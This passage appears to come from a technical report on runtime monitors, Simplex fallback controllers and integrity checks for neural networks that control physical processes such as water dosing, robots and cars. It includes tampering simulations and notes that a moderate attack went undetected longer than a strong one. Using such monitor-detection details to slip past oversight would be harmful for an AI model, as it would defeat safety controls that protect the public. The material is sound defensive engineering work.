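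A broader regulation on automated driving is close to adoption. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. According to a summary of the drafting work on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. Depending on the situation, it could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in a parking space.

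Choosing the wrong fallback can hurt people. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, designed its cars to pull over after some crashes and stay still after others. In 2023, one car mistook a collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging a pedestrian forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). The same component detected the crash and chose the response, so one misjudgement caused the wrong manoeuvre, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. The recall covered 950 vehicles. No integrity check had failed, but the case shows that a fallback needs as much testing as the controller it replaces.

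### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers safely on real equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*: a high-performance controller that engineers need not trust, a simple fallback controller that they do trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not do everything the other controller does; in a car, for example, it might only be able to stop.

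The monitor must switch while the fallback can still recover the process. For example, suppose a neural network controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 4 metres. With the inlet fully open and nothing flowing out, the level rises by 0.1 metres a minute. The monitor reads the level every half minute, and its sensor can be wrong by 0.05 metres. The fallback simply closes the valve, which takes two minutes. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the water rises as much as it would in one minute at full flow. The monitor must therefore switch at

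4.0 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 1) − 0.05 = 3.80 metres

At 3.95 metres the tank is not yet full, but the fallback could no longer prevent an overflow, because the water would rise another 0.1 metres while the valve closed. If a storm could double the inflow, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback at 3.65 metres.

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a motor-driven pendulum that a small neural network kept upright. They estimated the region from which the fallback could recover and gave every state a score, from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the region's edge. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, switching to the fallback when the score reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. After a hard push, the network began to lose control of the pendulum and the fallback recovered it.

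In a second test, a neural network drove a rover along a corridor. The monitor capped the rover's speed near walls and stopped the rover if it got too close. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The team also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate tampering. The rover began to weave, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a safety stop. The monitor and fallback ran on the same chip as the network but in an isolated area, so an intruder who controlled the network's software could not switch them off.

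*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how early the monitor has to act. The team injected faults that reversed the steering of a wheeled robot, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor predicted the robot's position a short time ahead and switched to the fallback if the fallback might not be able to recover from there. In an idealised simulation, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The table gives the combined results from the real robot.

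| Look-ahead | Handovers | Handovers in which the robot broke the limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The real robot had delays and wheel slip that the equations left out, so it needed a look-ahead up to 15 times as long. A longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch to the fallback earlier, which restricts the main controller more. Noise can also cause unnecessary switches. In one run, the robot's software replanned the path, the estimated curve jumped, and the fallback took over for a single control step.

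When a system has a fallback, a larger alteration does not necessarily do more harm. In Longari and colleagues' simulation of car brakes, a moderate attack added 1.3 metres to the braking distance, more than the strongest attack did, because the system took longer to detect it. Recovery is easy to design for brakes because the right response to an attack is always to stop the car. Longari and colleagues expect it to be harder for systems whose tasks change often.

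Simplex works without an integrity check because its monitor looks only at the state of the process. In a dosing plant, however, a dose that is a third too low may not make the water cloudy until hours later, when the badly treated water has already moved to the next stage. The plant should therefore switch to the fallback when a hash check fails, even if the water still looks fine.

A failed integrity check should also change how control returns to the main controller. In the pendulum and the wheeled robot, the main controller took over again as soon as the process had recovered. This makes sense after a push, but after a failed integrity check it would return control to the altered network. The handover should stay locked until a person clears it, as in the rover, where an operator has to acknowledge a safety stop.

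### From the alarm to the return to service

If there is time, staff should first confirm the failure with an independent check. For the dosing network, a second computer with its own copy of the reference model can compute the latest dose and compare it with the live dose. This takes less than a second, during which the pump can keep to its last confirmed dose. The second computer needs its own copy because a damaged reference file would make both checks fail if they shared it. A car has no time for this, so it should hand over first and confirm the failure once it has stopped.

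The fallback controller that then takes over must not depend on anything that could have changed along with the network. If it used the same normalisation constants, for instance, the misplaced decimal point described earlier would make muddy water look clear to the fallback too. A table that gives a dose for each range of raw turbidity readings avoids this problem. Engineers also need to decide how fast the fallback may change the dose, since a sudden jump could disturb later stages of treatment.

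Staff should copy the computer's memory before restarting it, because a restart erases the altered weights. They should hash the copy and store it offline with the disk contents, settings files and logs. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions for forensic analysis, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Investigators can then tell which commands came from the AI. If a supplier hosts the model, the utility cannot copy the memory, so its contract should require the supplier to do so.

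Comparing the altered copy with the reference model may suggest a cause. A single wrong bit suggests failing memory, though an attacker could also have flipped it. Small changes to nearly every weight suggest retraining or compression. If the altered copy exactly matches an older approved version, somebody probably reinstalled that version.

Staff can then restore the signed version, including the constants, limits and software listed on its manifest. It is safer to do this on a spare computer that was not connected during the incident, because malware like Stuxnet can infect a restored file again. Even on a clean computer, an intruder who still has a stolen password could repeat the change, so the fallback should stay in control until engineers have found how the change got in and closed that route, or replaced the memory if a fault there caused it. They should also check other plants that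 use the same supplier or maintenance laptop.

Before the network returns to service, it should pass its hash check and the full set of test queries. It can then run for a few days without controlling the pump, while staff compare its doses with those of the reference model. An engineer who did not make the repair should approve the return. UN Regulation 157 requires less for vehicles. After a stopping manoeuvre, a driver can reactivate the system only once the engine has been restarted and a self-check has passed. Restarting would clear a bit flip in memory, but it would reload an altered file, so the self-check has to verify the file's signature.

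### Weighing false alarms against misses

A check that allows for rounding or noise must trade false alarms against missed alterations, unlike a hash check, which fails on any difference. Nesti and colleagues warn that treating an unsafe state as safe is the more dangerous mistake. That is true of a single event, but false alarms can do more harm in total if they are much more frequent.

Suppose a supplier hosts the dosing network and the utility sends it 20 new test queries each day. An unaltered network answers 1 per cent of queries outside the tolerance, and an altered one 20 per cent. Somebody alters the network once in ten years on average. A false alarm costs £2,000, because staff have to run the plant on the fallback and investigate. Each time an altered network passes the daily test, it runs for another day, which costs £50,000 in badly treated water and repairs.

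If an unaltered network fails the daily test with probability a and an altered one with probability d, the yearly cost is

365 × a × £2,000 + 0.1 × (1 − d) / d × £50,000

If an altered network fails each test with probability d, and results on different days are independent, it passes an average of (1 − d) / d tests before it fails one.

| Wrong answers that trigger a handover | False handovers a year | Tests an altered network passes | Yearly cost of false handovers | Yearly cost of misses | Total |
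|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 66 | 0.01 | £132,900 | £60 | £133,000 |
| 2 or more | 6.2 | 0.07 | £12,300 | £370 | £12,700 |
| 3 or more | 0.37 | 0.26 | £730 | £1,300 | £2,000 |
| 4 or more | 0.02 | 0.70 | £30 | £3,500 | £3,500 |
| 5 or more | 0.0005 | 1.7 | £1 | £8,500 | £8,500 |

The cheapest rule is to hand over at three wrong answers, which makes the pass mark 18 correct answers out of 20. The strictest rule would cause more than one false handover a week, and staff would soon stop trusting it. The utility does not need a precise estimate of the damage, because three remains the best choice for any damage between about £16,000 and £625,000 a day.

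Confirming each alarm lowers the cost further. Suppose the utility sends another 20 queries after two wrong answers, and hands over only if at least two of the new queries also fail. False handovers then fall to about one every ten years, and the total cost to about £1,000 a year. This works only if the two sets of queries fail independently. If the supplier has moved the network to a different type of processor, both sets may fail for the same harmless reason.

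In a car, a missed alteration can kill someone, but so can an unnecessary stop on a motorway. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to use exact checks of the weights, which have almost no false alarms, and to avoid stopping a car because of one unusual statistic.

### When people take over

CISA and its partners ask operators to build in failsafes that return an AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when to switch. They also want a human involved when AI actively controls equipment. They recommend that incident plans cover attacks on the AI system and its failure, and explain how to bypass or replace it. They also recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions, which matters if the neural network is part of a vendor's sealed product.

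Staff might still take advice from a network that no longer controls the equipment. This is reasonable if the failed check was inconclusive, the process is slow and staff have another way to judge each recommendation. Operators of the dosing plant could compare the suggested dose with a laboratory test before they enter it. Without such a test, having a person enter the dose offers little protection, because 12 milligrams per litre looks normal to someone who does not know that the water is muddy. Once staff have confirmed an alteration, they should take advice only from the reference model, running on a clean computer.

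A system that only advises also needs a fallback. If NESO's solar forecast failed its check, control-room staff could return to an older method and hold more energy in reserve. The older method would be safer than an altered forecast but less accurate than the approved one, so it would cost more to use.

Manual control depends on people who still know how to do it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or their own senses. Setting doses by hand was slow even for K-water's operators, who did it routinely, and would probably take longer for someone who had not done it for three years. A plant could run on its fallback for one shift a month, sometimes when the water is muddy, to keep staff in practice and test whether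 the fallback still works.
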